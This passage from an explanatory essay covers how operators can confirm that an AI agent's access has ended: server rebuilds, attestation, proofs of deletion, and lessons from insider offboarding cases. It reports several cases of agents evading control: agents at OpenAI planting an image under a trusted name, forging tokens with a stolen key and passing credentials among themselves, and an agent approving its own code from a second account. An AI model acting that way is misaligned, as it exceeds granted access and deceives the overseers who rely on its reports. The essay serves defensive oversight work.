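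The new machine is also only as trustworthy as the image it starts from. From 9 July, agents at OpenAI put their own image into the package service's cache under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it, but a responder who relied on the name and rebuilt a machine from that cache could have reinstalled the agents' software. The operator should take the image from storage the agent could never write to, and compare its hash with one recorded elsewhere before the agent started. Restoring settings from a backup needs similar care, because a backup from the second week might contain the nightly job.

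Build servers are especially difficult because a company may use them to make the images from which it rebuilds its machines. Thompson's argument applies almost literally here. If the operator suspects that the agent altered a compiler, replacing the servers isn't enough, and someone must also use the new servers to recompile the programs built during those three weeks. Hugging Face reported that it had verified its container images (packaged programs ready to run) and published packages as clean. After an ordinary project, recompiling everything would be excessive without some sign of tampering.

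Whether to rebuild after a search is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the risk that access remains, *q* the share of that risk that a rebuild would remove, *D* the expected damage if access remains, and *C* the cost of the rebuild. Rebuilding is worth its cost if:

*p* × *q* × *D* > *C*

Suppose half the remaining risk is on the servers and the damage would be $2 million. If two checks share a blind spot, the remaining risk is 1.1%, and a rebuild is worth up to about $11,000. If the checks are independent, the remaining risk is 0.3%, and a rebuild is worth up to about $3,000. Better searching can therefore make a rebuild unnecessary, though a rebuild can replace some of the searching if it is cheap.

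A company that keeps its servers' settings in files it can apply to a new machine may be able to replace a build server in an afternoon. If engineers have adjusted the servers by hand for years, this could take weeks. Leftover access is also likely to do more damage on a build server than on most machines, since anyone who controls it may be able to alter software that customers install. For the company in the example, that risk probably justifies a rebuild if it has a clean image from before the agent's first day. If it doesn't, the first task is to make one on a machine that the agent never used.

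## Attestation and proofs of deletion

An operator who has rebuilt a server may still want proof that it is running the clean image and that the agent no longer holds the keys it once had. The agent's signature on its report proves neither. If the agent signs the sentence "I deleted the key", anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the sentence and that nobody has altered it since, but they can't confirm that it is true.

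A signature is more useful when the signer can observe the facts and the agent can't influence what the signer signs. Attestation applies this idea to machines by having trusted hardware or software sign a statement about what code a machine is running and with what settings. In remote attestation, another machine checks the statement over a network.

### How remote attestation works

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes three main roles. The attester is the machine that provides evidence about itself. The verifier judges that evidence, and the relying party uses the verdict to decide, for example, whether to let the machine into a network. In the running example, the build server would be the attester, a checking service run by the operator would be the verifier, and the company's source-code store could be the relying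 party.

A typical check has these steps:

1. When the server starts, code in read-only memory computes a hash of the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, before running it.
2. The bootloader computes a hash of the kernel, the core of the operating system, before running that. A protected component, often a separate security chip, keeps both hashes where later software can't replace them.
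3. The verifier sends the server a fresh random number.
4. The protected component signs the hashes together with the random number, using a private key that should never leave it.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, compares the hashes with reference values (the hashes of approved software), and sends its verdict to the relying party.

The first two steps are called measured boot. The random number stops a server from replaying a signed answer that it gave before it was compromised.

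Measured boot partly answers Thompson's objection that a machine's own tools can't settle doubts about that machine. An altered kernel can't report a false hash of itself, because the bootloader has already recorded the true one. But no layer measures the code in read-only memory, so the operator has to trust the manufacturer that vouches for it. The operator also has to trust the reference values, since a match shows only that the kernel is the approved version, and a flawed kernel may have been approved.

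### What it would establish on the build servers

Suppose the build server started on day 1, the agent added its nightly job during the first week, and the verifier sends its random number on day 21. The server then returns a fresh signature on hashes from day 1. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may sign values long after it collected them, and the verifier can't detect the delay from the random number. The operator should therefore restart the server before the check.

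Even after a restart, the nightly job would probably go unnoticed. It is a line in a schedule file, which the hashes of the bootloader and kernel don't cover. Measuring the entire disk would cover it, but a build server's disk changes too often for the result to match a reference value.

| What the operator wants to know | Whether attestation can answer |
|---|---|
| Did this server start the approved kernel? | Yes, if the hardware and the reference values are sound |
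| Is the nightly job gone? | Only if the measurement covers the job schedule |
| Has anything changed since the measurement? | No |
| Does another machine hold a copy of the token? | No |
| Does the cloud account contain a third key? | No |
| Does the partner's service still accept the agent? | No |

Attestation is most useful here right after a rebuild, when the whole disk should still match the clean image. At OpenAI in July, agents put their own image into a cache under a trusted name. A machine that started from it would have produced the wrong hash despite the image's trusted name, as long as the measurement covered the part the agents had changed and the reference value came from the genuine image.

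An operator can also make access depend on attestation. In one use that Birkholz and colleagues describe, a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that has passed attestation. The operator's token service could likewise refuse to renew a build server's one-hour token unless the server has just passed. A server that fails or doesn't answer would lose access within the hour, without cooperation from the agent.

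The main drawback of attestation is maintenance. Every legitimate update changes the hashes, so someone has to update the reference values first or the builds will stop. The evidence also reveals which software versions a machine runs, which would help an attacker who obtained it.

### Attesting an agent and its actions

The chain of measurements can continue upwards. The kernel can measure an application before starting it, and the application could be the software that runs an agent. That software could in turn compute a hash of the model's weights. Proposals for attesting AI agents differ mainly in what the signature covers, and each choice proves something different about self-revocation:

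| What gets signed | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's software, settings and model weights | This machine loaded the approved agent | What the agent did afterwards |
| Each action the agent takes through its tools | The agent's software recorded this request | Actions by another route, and whether the request succeeded |
| The issuer's reply to a revocation request | The issuer gave this answer | Credentials that nobody asked the issuer to revoke |

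Attesting the weights lets an operator who has approved one model check that nobody has replaced it with another. But the same weights can remove five items in one run and four in the next, so their hash does not show whether a clean-up was complete. Attesting machines would not have led OpenAI to the forgotten checkpoint it found on 29 July either, unless every machine able to run a model had to be attested.

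Signed actions come closer to what the operator wants, but an action can still be missing from the record, like the email in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*.

An issuer's signed reply is the strongest of these because the issuer decides whether a key is valid. An agent that says the second key has been revoked is only reporting the issuer's decision. However, the reply has to name the key. An OAuth issuer's success code would be poor evidence even if it were signed, because the issuer sends the same code for a mistyped token.

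All of this depends on the signing keys staying secret. Anyone who extracts a machine's attestation key can sign false evidence for it, and physical attacks published in 2025 weakened some of the hardware meant to prevent this. An agent that works only through software can't carry out a physical attack itself. The risk of such an attack is greater when the operator rents machines in a building someone else controls. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may deserve trust on one's own premises that it would not deserve elsewhere.

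### Why nobody can prove they have no copy

At best, attestation describes one machine. If a key is ordinary data, an operator cannot verify that the agent has kept no copy of it *anywhere*.

Proving possession is easy. The operator sends a random number, the agent signs it with the key, and the valid signature shows that the agent had the key or could get somebody else to use it. Proving the opposite fails for a simple reason. Imagine any test that an honest agent can pass after deleting its key:

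1. A dishonest agent copies the key to a second place before the test begins.
2. It then does exactly what the honest agent does, including deleting the original.
3. Copying leaves no trace in the original, so both agents give the same answers.
4. The dishonest agent passes whenever the honest one would.

A better test doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on the test's questions. An access log on the machine might record that somebody read the key file, but the agent had to read the key to use it, and the log can't show whether the agent also kept a copy.

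Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare returning an encrypted file with returning a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe unopened proves that they can't get at its contents later, even if they learn the combination. Returning an encrypted file doesn't prove this, because the person may have kept a copy that they could decrypt if the key is revealed.

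The argument assumes that the dishonest agent has somewhere to put the copy and that a copy can be made. Researchers have found a method for removing each assumption, but both methods require conditions that a build server doesn't meet.

### Filling the memory

In a proof of secure erasure, the verifier sends a device enough random data to fill its whole writable memory, leaving no room for a copy of the old data. The verifier then asks for something the device can produce only if it has stored all the random data. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes the simplest version, in which the verifier just asks for the random data back.

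*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) credits Perito and Tsudik with introducing the earliest software-based protocol of this kind in 2010. In their version, the device returns only a short keyed hash of the random data, and the last bits of that data serve as the key. Because the key arrives last, the device has to store all the data before it can start computing the hash. If it had the key at the start, it could process each piece as it arrived and then discard it.

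One of the devices that Gil-Pons and colleagues tested has 138 kilobytes of memory. If it receives 138 kilobytes of random data but secretly keeps a 40-byte token, it has no room for 40 bytes of the data, because random data can't be compressed. Those 40 bytes are 320 bits, so guessing them would be harder than guessing the 256-bit answer directly, which has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of success. A device that kept only two bytes would have to guess 16 missing bits, with a 1 in 65,536 chance of success.

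The calculation assumes that the verifier knows how much memory the device has and that the device gets no outside help. A device with a network connection could send its token to another computer and retrieve it after the test, or have the other computer work out the answer. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumption of no outside help with the weaker assumption that such help is slow. The verifier sends a series of quick challenges and times the replies, so a device that has to consult a distant computer answers too late.

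The relaxed protocols don't guarantee that the device has erased everything, and a credential is small enough to fit in almost any space left unerased. In an example from Gil-Pons and colleagues, 71 timed exchanges with a device that has 8 kilobytes of memory guarantee the erasure of 90% of it, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that a cheating device passes. The remaining 10%, about 800 bytes, may be too small for some of the malicious programs these protocols are meant to remove, but it could hold twenty 40-character keys. An older protocol guarantees the erasure of only one thirty-second of the memory.

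Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven protocols on three low-cost devices and found them feasible, although slow devices may need several seconds. No protocol was best in every setting. For a build server with a one-terabyte disk, sending the random data over a one-gigabit connection would take more than two hours, which is tolerable. The isolation is the main obstacle, because the agent had three weeks on a connected machine when it could have copied the token elsewhere, and erasing the server now wouldn't affect such a copy. An operator who can disconnect the server and control what runs on it can also just replace the disk.

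### Data that can't be copied

The other way to prove deletion is to make the data impossible to copy. Under the "no-cloning" rule of quantum physics, nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam used this rule to design encryption with certified deletion, in which the holder of an encrypted message can prove to the sender that they have given up any chance of reading it.

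The sender, Alice, encodes random bits in single particles, such as photons. She can encode each bit in either of two ways. Measuring a photon in the way that matches its encoding gives the right bit, while measuring it in the other way gives a random result and destroys the original bit. Only Alice knows which encoding each photon has. She uses the bits in one encoding to scramble the message and keeps the bits in the other as a check. With six photons, it could look like this:

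| Photon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | message | check | check | message | check | message |
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To delete the message, the holder, Bob, measures all six photons in the way that suits the check bits and sends Alice the results. Photons 2, 3 and 5 give 0, 1 and 0, as she expects. The other three give random results, and the bits that would unscramble the message no longer exist. Bob could instead measure all six in the way that suits the message bits, so that he could unscramble the message once the decryption key leaked. He would then have to guess the three check bits, with a 1 in 8 chance of getting them all right. With 20 check bits, the chance falls to about one in a million.

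Bob could measure halfway between the two, which gives him partial information about both kinds of bit. Alice scrambles the message with a hash of the message bits so that partial knowledge of them is useless. The full scheme also corrects the errors that real equipment makes.

The proof works only if Bob receives the decryption key after he has deleted the message. If he had the key earlier, he could read the message, keep an ordinary copy and still produce a valid certificate. Certified deletion is therefore nearly useless for a credential that an agent has used, because the agent needed it in readable form to present it to the provider and could have copied it then. The method could cover a sealed emergency credential that the agent carried and never opened, but the operator could handle that case more simply by never releasing the decryption key.

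### How practical certified deletion is

Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi (2023), in *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion*, carried out the first experiment. They sent single photons from one part of an optical set-up to another, and the receiver either read the message or deleted it. In the basic version, where each photon can take two values, the error rate was 0.96%, far below the 11% at which the method stops working. Versions with four or eight values carried more of the message per photon but had error rates of 2.4% and 7.2%.

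Their receiver had to choose between reading and deleting as each photon arrived, because there was no practical way to store the photons. Storage has since improved. *Efficient integrated quantum memory based on a waveguide cavity* (2026) reports a device that stores and returns 77.5% of the photon states that encode bits, with a fidelity of 99.3%. An error of 0.7% would not prevent certified deletion. Losing more than a fifth of the photons is a bigger problem, because a dishonest holder could keep some and report them as lost.

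Storage times are also far too short for a three-week project, which lasts about 30,000 minutes. Santos, Tirler and colleagues (2026), in *Device-independent quantum memory certification in two-point measurement experiments*, certified 35 milliseconds of storage by a method that requires no trust in the equipment. Other devices have longer storage times, and *Minute-Scale Photonic Quantum Memory* (2025) concerns storage for about a minute.

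*Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) shows that, in theory, the data's owner doesn't need quantum equipment. The owner exchanges ordinary messages with a server, which prepares the quantum state, and anyone can check the resulting deletion certificate. The owner can also retrieve the data and delete it from the server in one procedure. But the server needs a quantum computer, probably far more capable than the optics in the 2023 experiment. The scheme's security also depends on a mathematical problem remaining hard to solve, an assumption that Broadbent and Islam's scheme doesn't need.

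No operator can use any of this on a build server today.

### What a sanitisation certificate records

Organisations that throw away disks have long had to document deletion without being able to prove it. NIST published the current edition of its guidelines for this, Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88), in September 2025. Sanitisation means making the data on a disk or other medium infeasible to recover for a given level of effort. The details below come from the July 2025 public draft, and the final text may differ on some of them.

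The draft distinguishes verification, which checks whether the chosen technique finished successfully (for example, by reading the tool's completion status), from validation, which checks whether the data is beyond recovery. Validation can fail even when verification succeeds. For example, a drive may have 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, of which its user can address only 900. A tool can overwrite those 900 without an error and leave old data in the other 124. The hidden space would also undermine a proof of erasure that relied on the advertised size. An agent that reports "I deleted the key" offers something like verification, but the operator needs validation that the key can't be recovered.

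After the work, somebody completes a certificate for each device. It records the serial number, the method, the tool and its version, how the result was verified, and the name and signature of the person responsible. An operator could use much the same form for a credential:

| On the certificate for a disk | On a record for the agent's second key |
|---|---|
| Serial number | The key's identifier and its issuer |
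| Sanitisation method and tool | Revocation, and the account that requested it |
| Verification method | The issuer's status, and refused requests after the propagation delay |
| Name, date and signature | The person who ran the tests, and when |

Such a record is useful because it names a responsible person other than the agent and gives details that somebody else can check.

Chandramouli and Hibbard also recognise the problem of completeness. If an organisation doesn't track its devices from the time they arrive, its certificates show that particular devices were sanitised but not that all of them were.

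Cryptographic erase, one of the techniques in the draft, requires deleting only a small key instead of a large amount of data. A device stores everything in encrypted form, and the owner destroys the encryption key. This typically takes a fraction of a second, and it may be the only thorough option for cloud storage, because customers can't reach the physical disks. But it works only if every copy of the key is gone, including backups, and nobody can prove that for a key any more than for the data itself.

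### If the cryptography itself weakens

Signed evidence and cryptographic erase both depend on the underlying mathematics being sound. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

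Nobody outside can yet tell which signatures, if any, the weaknesses would let someone forge. Signatures may be affected, because the recommended remedy is NIST's post-quantum standards, which replace the algorithms used for signatures and for agreeing on secret keys. Attestation, signed logs and self-contained tokens all rely on signatures. Disk encryption normally uses different types of algorithm, so cryptographic erase is probably less exposed. Chandramouli and Hibbard say, however, that erased data is only as safe as the weaker of the key and the algorithm.

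A forgeable signature would do more damage to tokens than to old evidence. Anyone who could forge an issuer's signature could create working tokens, much as the agents at OpenAI did with a stolen signing key. Old attestations and logs would still be useful as evidence if an outside witness had stored a hash of them before forgery became possible, as long as the hash function remained secure.

Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up the switch to post-quantum algorithms in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. It makes sense for an operator about to set up attestation or signed logs to choose products that already support the new standards, or that can at least change algorithms without new hardware. A security chip with an older algorithm built in may be impossible to update.

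### Making the copy worthless

For credentials, the operator can avoid having to prove deletion by revoking the token at the issuer, which makes every copy useless. If the agent had copied its token to ten places and the operator knew of only one, proving deletion would require finding the other nine and showing that no more exist.

Revocation only helps with secrets whose value depends on an issuer. If the agent copied customer records, no one can make the copy unreadable. Similarly, replacing a decryption key protects new files but not old ones that somebody has already copied. If there is serious doubt about the agent, the operator has to treat such data as disclosed, even if the deletion comes with a certificate.

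This is easier to prevent for decryption keys than for data. An operator can keep the key in a separate service that decrypts individual files at the agent's request and never hands over the key. The agent then holds only a credential for that service, and the operator can revoke the credential when the project ends. The operator cannot take back files the agent has already decrypted, but can identify them from the service's log.

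## What employee offboarding teaches and where the comparison fails

Employers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a departing employee may still have passwords, keys and a laptop. Offboarding is how an organisation ends a departing person's or machine's access. A careful employer may ask departing employees what access they have, but doesn't depend on them to remove it.

*Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), from CERT researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, offers some of the most detailed public guidance. It recommends 22 practices based on more than 3,000 cases in which insiders harmed their organisations. These include strict account management, control over changes to systems, and a termination procedure with a checklist. All the cases ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, so they exclude incidents that employers missed or kept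 quiet. ODNI's *Govt Best Practices Guide for Insider Threat* (2024), from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, refers to significant under-reporting.

Suppose a human engineer has run the build servers for three years and the company decides to dismiss them. A sound procedure would have these steps:

1. Throughout the engineer's employment, the company keeps a list of every account, key and device it has given them.
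2. Before anyone tells the engineer, the manager and the IT department agree on a time.
3. At that time, an administrator disables the engineer's accounts and ends their open sessions, and somebody collects the laptop.
4. The company changes every password the engineer shared with colleagues, because disabling the engineer's own account doesn't affect those.
5. A colleague reviews the engineer's recent changes and downloads for anything that would still run or still give access.

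The US health department's newsletter *Insider Threats and Termination Procedures* (2017) describes data breaches by current and former staff as a recurring problem in many industries. The Massachusetts Comptroller's *Revocation of security access required within 24 hours of major employment change* sets that deadline for state departments and warns that disabling network access alone isn't sufficient. IT staff must also remove access to each application and data store, and they, rather than the departing employee, record every deactivation.

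Many employers also ask departing employees to sign a statement that they have returned everything. Signing may remind an honest person of a forgotten key, and if the statement turns out to be false, it may help the employer in court. But a sensible employer still closes the person's accounts rather than relying on the signature.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can both do something improper and hide it. For example, a company may let one employee enter a payment but require another to approve it. In offboarding, a manager decides when access should end, an administrator removes it, and a third person checks the result against the list. The third person can catch an account the administrator forgot, and a dishonest departing employee would need an accomplice.

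An operator who tells an agent to remove its own access and report back is asking it to act as departing employee, administrator and checker. The agent can still help with the removal, much as an employee can hand in their keys, provided that somebody else checks that nothing was missed.

### Davis Lu at Eaton

Davis Lu was a software developer from 2007 to 2019 at a company that Security Boulevard's *Developer Sentenced to Four Years for Sabotaging Employer’s Systems* (2025) identifies as Eaton, a maker of power management equipment. A reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, he had put malicious code on the company's systems by 4 August 2019, including code that would lock out all users if the company disabled his account. This code took effect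 automatically on 9 September, when the company put him on leave and asked for his laptop, and it disrupted thousands of users around the world.

A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. He maintains his innocence. Eaton's investigators put the losses at more than $360,000 and reported that removing his code took more than a year.

Any checklist would require disabling a departing employee's account, but here that step triggered the damage. The review of recent changes failed, since Lu's code had been in place for at least five weeks. Gardner and colleagues also recommend system change controls, which usually mean that a second person inspects a change before it goes live. Either Eaton had no such control over the systems Lu used, or his code got past it.

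An agent could cause a smaller version of this without bad intent. If the build-server agent wrote scripts that depend on its own key, the builds will stop when the operator deletes that key. The operator should therefore find out what uses a key before revoking it, except in an emergency.

### The Akhter brothers at Opexus

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who are twins, worked for Opexus, a company that provides software to more than 45 US federal agencies and hosts data for some of them. When Opexus discovered that Sohaib had a felony conviction, it dismissed both brothers in one remote meeting on 18 February 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) sets out what happened next:

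| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Opexus dismisses the brothers and disables Sohaib's account and remote connection |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb connects and tells his brother that he still has access |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb gives the command to delete a government agency's database |
| 4:58 p.m. | Muneeb deletes a Department of Homeland Security database |
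| 5:52 p.m. | By now, Muneeb has deleted about 96 databases |

Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud in April 2026. In May, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The court had scheduled Sohaib's sentencing for 9 September. The Justice Department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026 but doesn't specify which brother it is for.

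Opexus cut off Sohaib's access on time but missed his brother's. If an administrator had disabled Sohaib's account and reported "access removed", the report would have been correct but incomplete. In CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, the company admits that "the terminations were not handled in an appropriate manner". It also retrained its human resources staff to follow its standard procedures, so the main problem was probably that staff had not followed existing procedures.

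Opexus could have met a 24-hour deadline for revoking access that day and still lost all 96 databases, because they were deleted within the first hour. That deadline suits a retirement, but in a dismissal, access has to end before or at the moment the person hears the news.

The company also didn't get its equipment back in time. Three days after the meeting, according to the indictment, a co-conspirator wiped both brothers' company laptops.

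Cutting off both accounts on time would not have protected passwords that had already been copied. The indictment alleges that Muneeb had transferred about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network to computers he controlled. They belonged to members of the public who used a government website that Opexus maintained. Some had used the same password elsewhere, and he allegedly used these passwords to enter email, airline and bank accounts until December 2025. Opexus could not revoke a password at somebody's bank. It could only have warned the people affected, and it needed a record of what Muneeb had copied to do so. An operator is in the same position if an agent has read other people's passwords.

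### A former employee's account in a state government

A forgotten account can cause harm even if the departing employee is honest. In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported in *Threat Actor Leverages Compromised Account of Former Employee* that an intruder had broken into a state government organisation using a former employee's administrator account, which the organisation had not disabled promptly. The intruder probably found the password among data leaked in a separate breach. The intrusion came to light after documents about the organisation's users and computers appeared on a site that trades in stolen data.

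The damage went beyond that account. A server the former employee had managed also stored the credentials of a second administrator with much wider rights, and the intruder probably took them from there. Neither account required a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

The organisation had failed to close the leaver's account or change a colleague's credentials on a server the leaver had run. Afterwards it disabled the account, took offline two servers associated with the leaver, and reset every user's password. CISA advises organisations to check continuously for unneeded accounts, which would catch an account missed on the day of departure.

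Nothing in CISA's account suggests that the former employee took part. They could have signed a truthful statement that they had kept nothing and would never log in again, and the intruder would still have got in. Similarly, an agent can truthfully report that it has stopped using a key, but anyone else who holds a copy may still be able to use it.

### Who offboards an agent

ODNI defines an insider as "any person with authorized access" to an organisation's resources, and Gardner and colleagues refer to an individual who has or had such access. Neither definition covers an agent. This matters in practice because offboarding normally starts when the human resources department records a departure, and no such record is made when an agent finishes its work. The agent's accounts stay open after the project ends because nobody was responsible for closing them.

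OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, puts "improper offboarding" first in its 2025 list of risks from non-human identities, which are the accounts and keys that software uses. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper proposing a project on how organisations should identify software agents and authorise their actions.

Each agent needs an owner, a named person who keeps the list of its credentials and has to revoke them by a set date. The owner's own offboarding has to include handing the agent to a colleague or retiring it. Otherwise, when the engineer who set up the build-server agent resigns, the company will close the engineer's account but leave the agent's active with nobody responsible for it.

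Nadella (2026), the chief executive of Microsoft, takes the comparison with employees furthest in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. He notes that engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular code but can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, yet companies give models sensitive data and the power to act on it. He argues that any capable actor with that much access may make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, whether or not it is malicious. Companies should therefore apply what they have learned from managing powerful employees, by giving each model an identity, limiting its privileges, logging its actions and keeping the controls where the model can't change them.

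Several of his principles apply to self-revocation. No model should be responsible for verifying its own work, and no single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence used to judge it. A company should be able to reproduce how a result came about "without relying on the model to attest to it". An authorised person should be able to pause a model mid-task. Under these rules, an agent may remove its own access, but its report can't be the reason for believing that the access is gone.

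Microsoft sells identity and security software, so Nadella has an interest in the conclusion, though the Opexus and state government cases support it independently. His demand that every meaningful action leave tamper-proof evidence is harder to meet than he suggests, because no log covers systems it isn't connected to. He concedes that models checking other models may only produce "nested black boxes".

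According to the business adviser Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Nadella repeated the argument in Sydney in November. Organisations know what to do about insiders but sometimes fail to do it for a particular account, so Neely is too generous in adding that they solved this problem for people generations ago. Agents will give them many more chances to fail. A company that loses 20 employees a year and handles 99% of departures correctly makes a mistake about once in five years. If it also retires 2,000 agents a year at the same success rate, it makes about 20 more mistakes every year.

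### What makes agents harder to offboard

An employee who thinks of copying Lu knows that Lu went to prison, but an operator can't threaten an agent with prison, a lawsuit or the loss of a career. CERT's collection couldn't include a case with an agent as the perpetrator, because it is limited to cases in which a court has convicted the perpetrator or found them liable.

The threat of punishment is an imperfect control over people as well. Both Akhters had gone to prison after pleading guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access computers without authorisation. Their reputation should have warned Opexus, but its background checks covered only seven years. When it hired Muneeb in October 2023, his check reached back to about October 2016, a year after he was sentenced. A model's record is easier to look up than a person's because what researchers publish about one model applies to every copy of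 it. That record helps the operator decide how much access to give, but there is little reason to think it deters the agent.

Employees and agents also tend to have different reasons for keeping access. Prosecutors linked Lu's sabotage to his reduced role, and the Akhters acted minutes after losing their jobs. Gardner and colleagues recommend some practices that address such motives by reducing stress at work and rewarding loyalty. An agent is more likely to keep a key because it still has a task to complete, so clearly telling it that the task is over may help more than treating it well.

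An agent can act faster than a person, which leaves less time to revoke its access. Muneeb deleted 96 databases in about 56 minutes, or about 35 seconds each. An agent with the same access might finish in less time than an administrator takes to open the list of accounts. Muneeb gave his first deletion command about six minutes after he was dismissed, so Opexus had a few minutes to notice that his account was still open. With an agent, there might be no such interval.

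Copies of an agent create a different difficulty. Opexus had two people to remove and missed one, who immediately told the other. An operator may run fifty copies of an agent at once, and at OpenAI in July, agents passed credentials to one another through a message board. If all fifty share one account, the operator can end their access with a single revocation but can't tell from the log which copy did what. Giving each copy its own account solves that but leaves fifty accounts to close. A reasonable compromise is to give each copy its own short-lived token, issued under one parent identity that the operator can disable. Each token then appears separately in the log, and disabling the parent stops all renewals.

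Copies also weaken separation of duties, because two copies of one model aren't much like two people. Let *p* be the probability that an approver accepts an improper request, and *ρ* the correlation between the two approvers' decisions, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. Then the probability that both accept is:

P(both accept) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If each approver accepts 5% of improper requests and their decisions are independent, 0.25% get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% do, and if the two always agree, 5% do, so the second approver adds nothing. Nobody has published the correlation for two copies of an agent approving a clean-up, but copies that read the same notes probably tend to agree. An agent may also invent the second approver, as one did in AISI's hacking exercise when it vouched for its own code from another account.

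### What makes agents easier to offboard

An operator can pause an agent mid-task, preserve its exact state and question it a week later, which an employer can't do with a person. The operator can also revoke the agent's access before telling it that the project is over. If Opexus could have done the same with the Akhters, they would have had no chance to retaliate.

The Lu case shows a limit to this advantage. Lu's code responded to the state of his account and needed no action from him at the time. Similarly, keeping an agent uninformed has no effect on programs it has left running. An innocent nightly job might request a new key whenever the old one fails. The operator should suspend such jobs together with the agent, and read them before revoking the keys they use.

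Employers who dismiss someone without notice lose the chance of a proper handover. A dismissed engineer might have told them, for example, that the builds depend on a particular account. An operator can get a handover from an agent without giving it notice, by pausing the original and questioning a copy that has no working credentials and no tools for changing anything.

An employee can refuse an exit interview, and the employer can't repeat it with a person who has forgotten the earlier questions. An operator can start ten copies of an agent from the same saved session and question each one differently. The operator could ask one copy to list every credential it created, and another to explain what would stop working if the operator deleted the original key. Agreement between the copies is weak evidence because they share the same notes, but if one copy mentions an account that the other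 nine left out, the operator can check that account with the issuer.

An operator can also rerun parts of an agent's work. Suppose the operator restores the agent's saved state 100 times, connects it to simulated services, and tells it each time that the project is closing. If the agent never tries to keep a key, the true rate of such attempts in those conditions is probably below 3%. However, the agent may recognise the simulation and behave differently when a real project closes.

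A better use of the same method may be to rerun only the beginning of the job. The operator could give the agent's first few days of instructions to 20 new copies in a clean test environment and list everything they create. If 12 of the 20 create a second cloud key, the operator should look for one in the real account, even if there is no record of it in the agent's notes. Models don't produce the same output every time, so the operator can use these runs only to decide where to search, not to produce the exact reconstruction that Nadella asks for. Rerunning all three weeks 20 times would cost far more than it is worth.

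### Which practices carry over

| Practice for employees | For an agent | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory from the first day | Unchanged | Nothing, though the agent may create items faster than anyone lists them |
| Have someone other than the leaver remove access | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Change shared secrets | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Start when a departure is on record | Needs altering | The owner sets an end date when the agent starts |
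| Remove access within 24 hours | Needs altering | Access ends before the agent learns of it, and for all copies together |
| Review recent activity | Needs altering | The review covers every session and every running program |
| Divide duties between two people | Needs altering | The second party is a person or a different model with its own information |
| Hold an exit interview | Needs altering | The operator questions saved copies that have no access |
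| Check background and references | Needs altering | Published tests of the model replace a personal history |
| Obtain a signed statement | Loses most of its force | It remains useful as a list of places to search |
| Rely on loyalty or fear of punishment | Loses its force | Only the people responsible for the agent can face consequences |

The three practices that carry over unchanged would also have helped most at Opexus and in the state government, and none requires new technology. The practices that must be adapted for agents take more work. Reviewing recent activity is probably the hardest, because an agent produces much more activity than an employee does.

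A signed statement can regain some of its value if a person signs it instead of the agent. The agent's owner could sign a record that all five pieces of access on the build servers have ended, with the issuer's evidence for each. The owner may have to answer for that signature, and so has a good reason to look at the cloud provider's list before signing. A second person should check the record, since the owner may be in a hurry to close the project.
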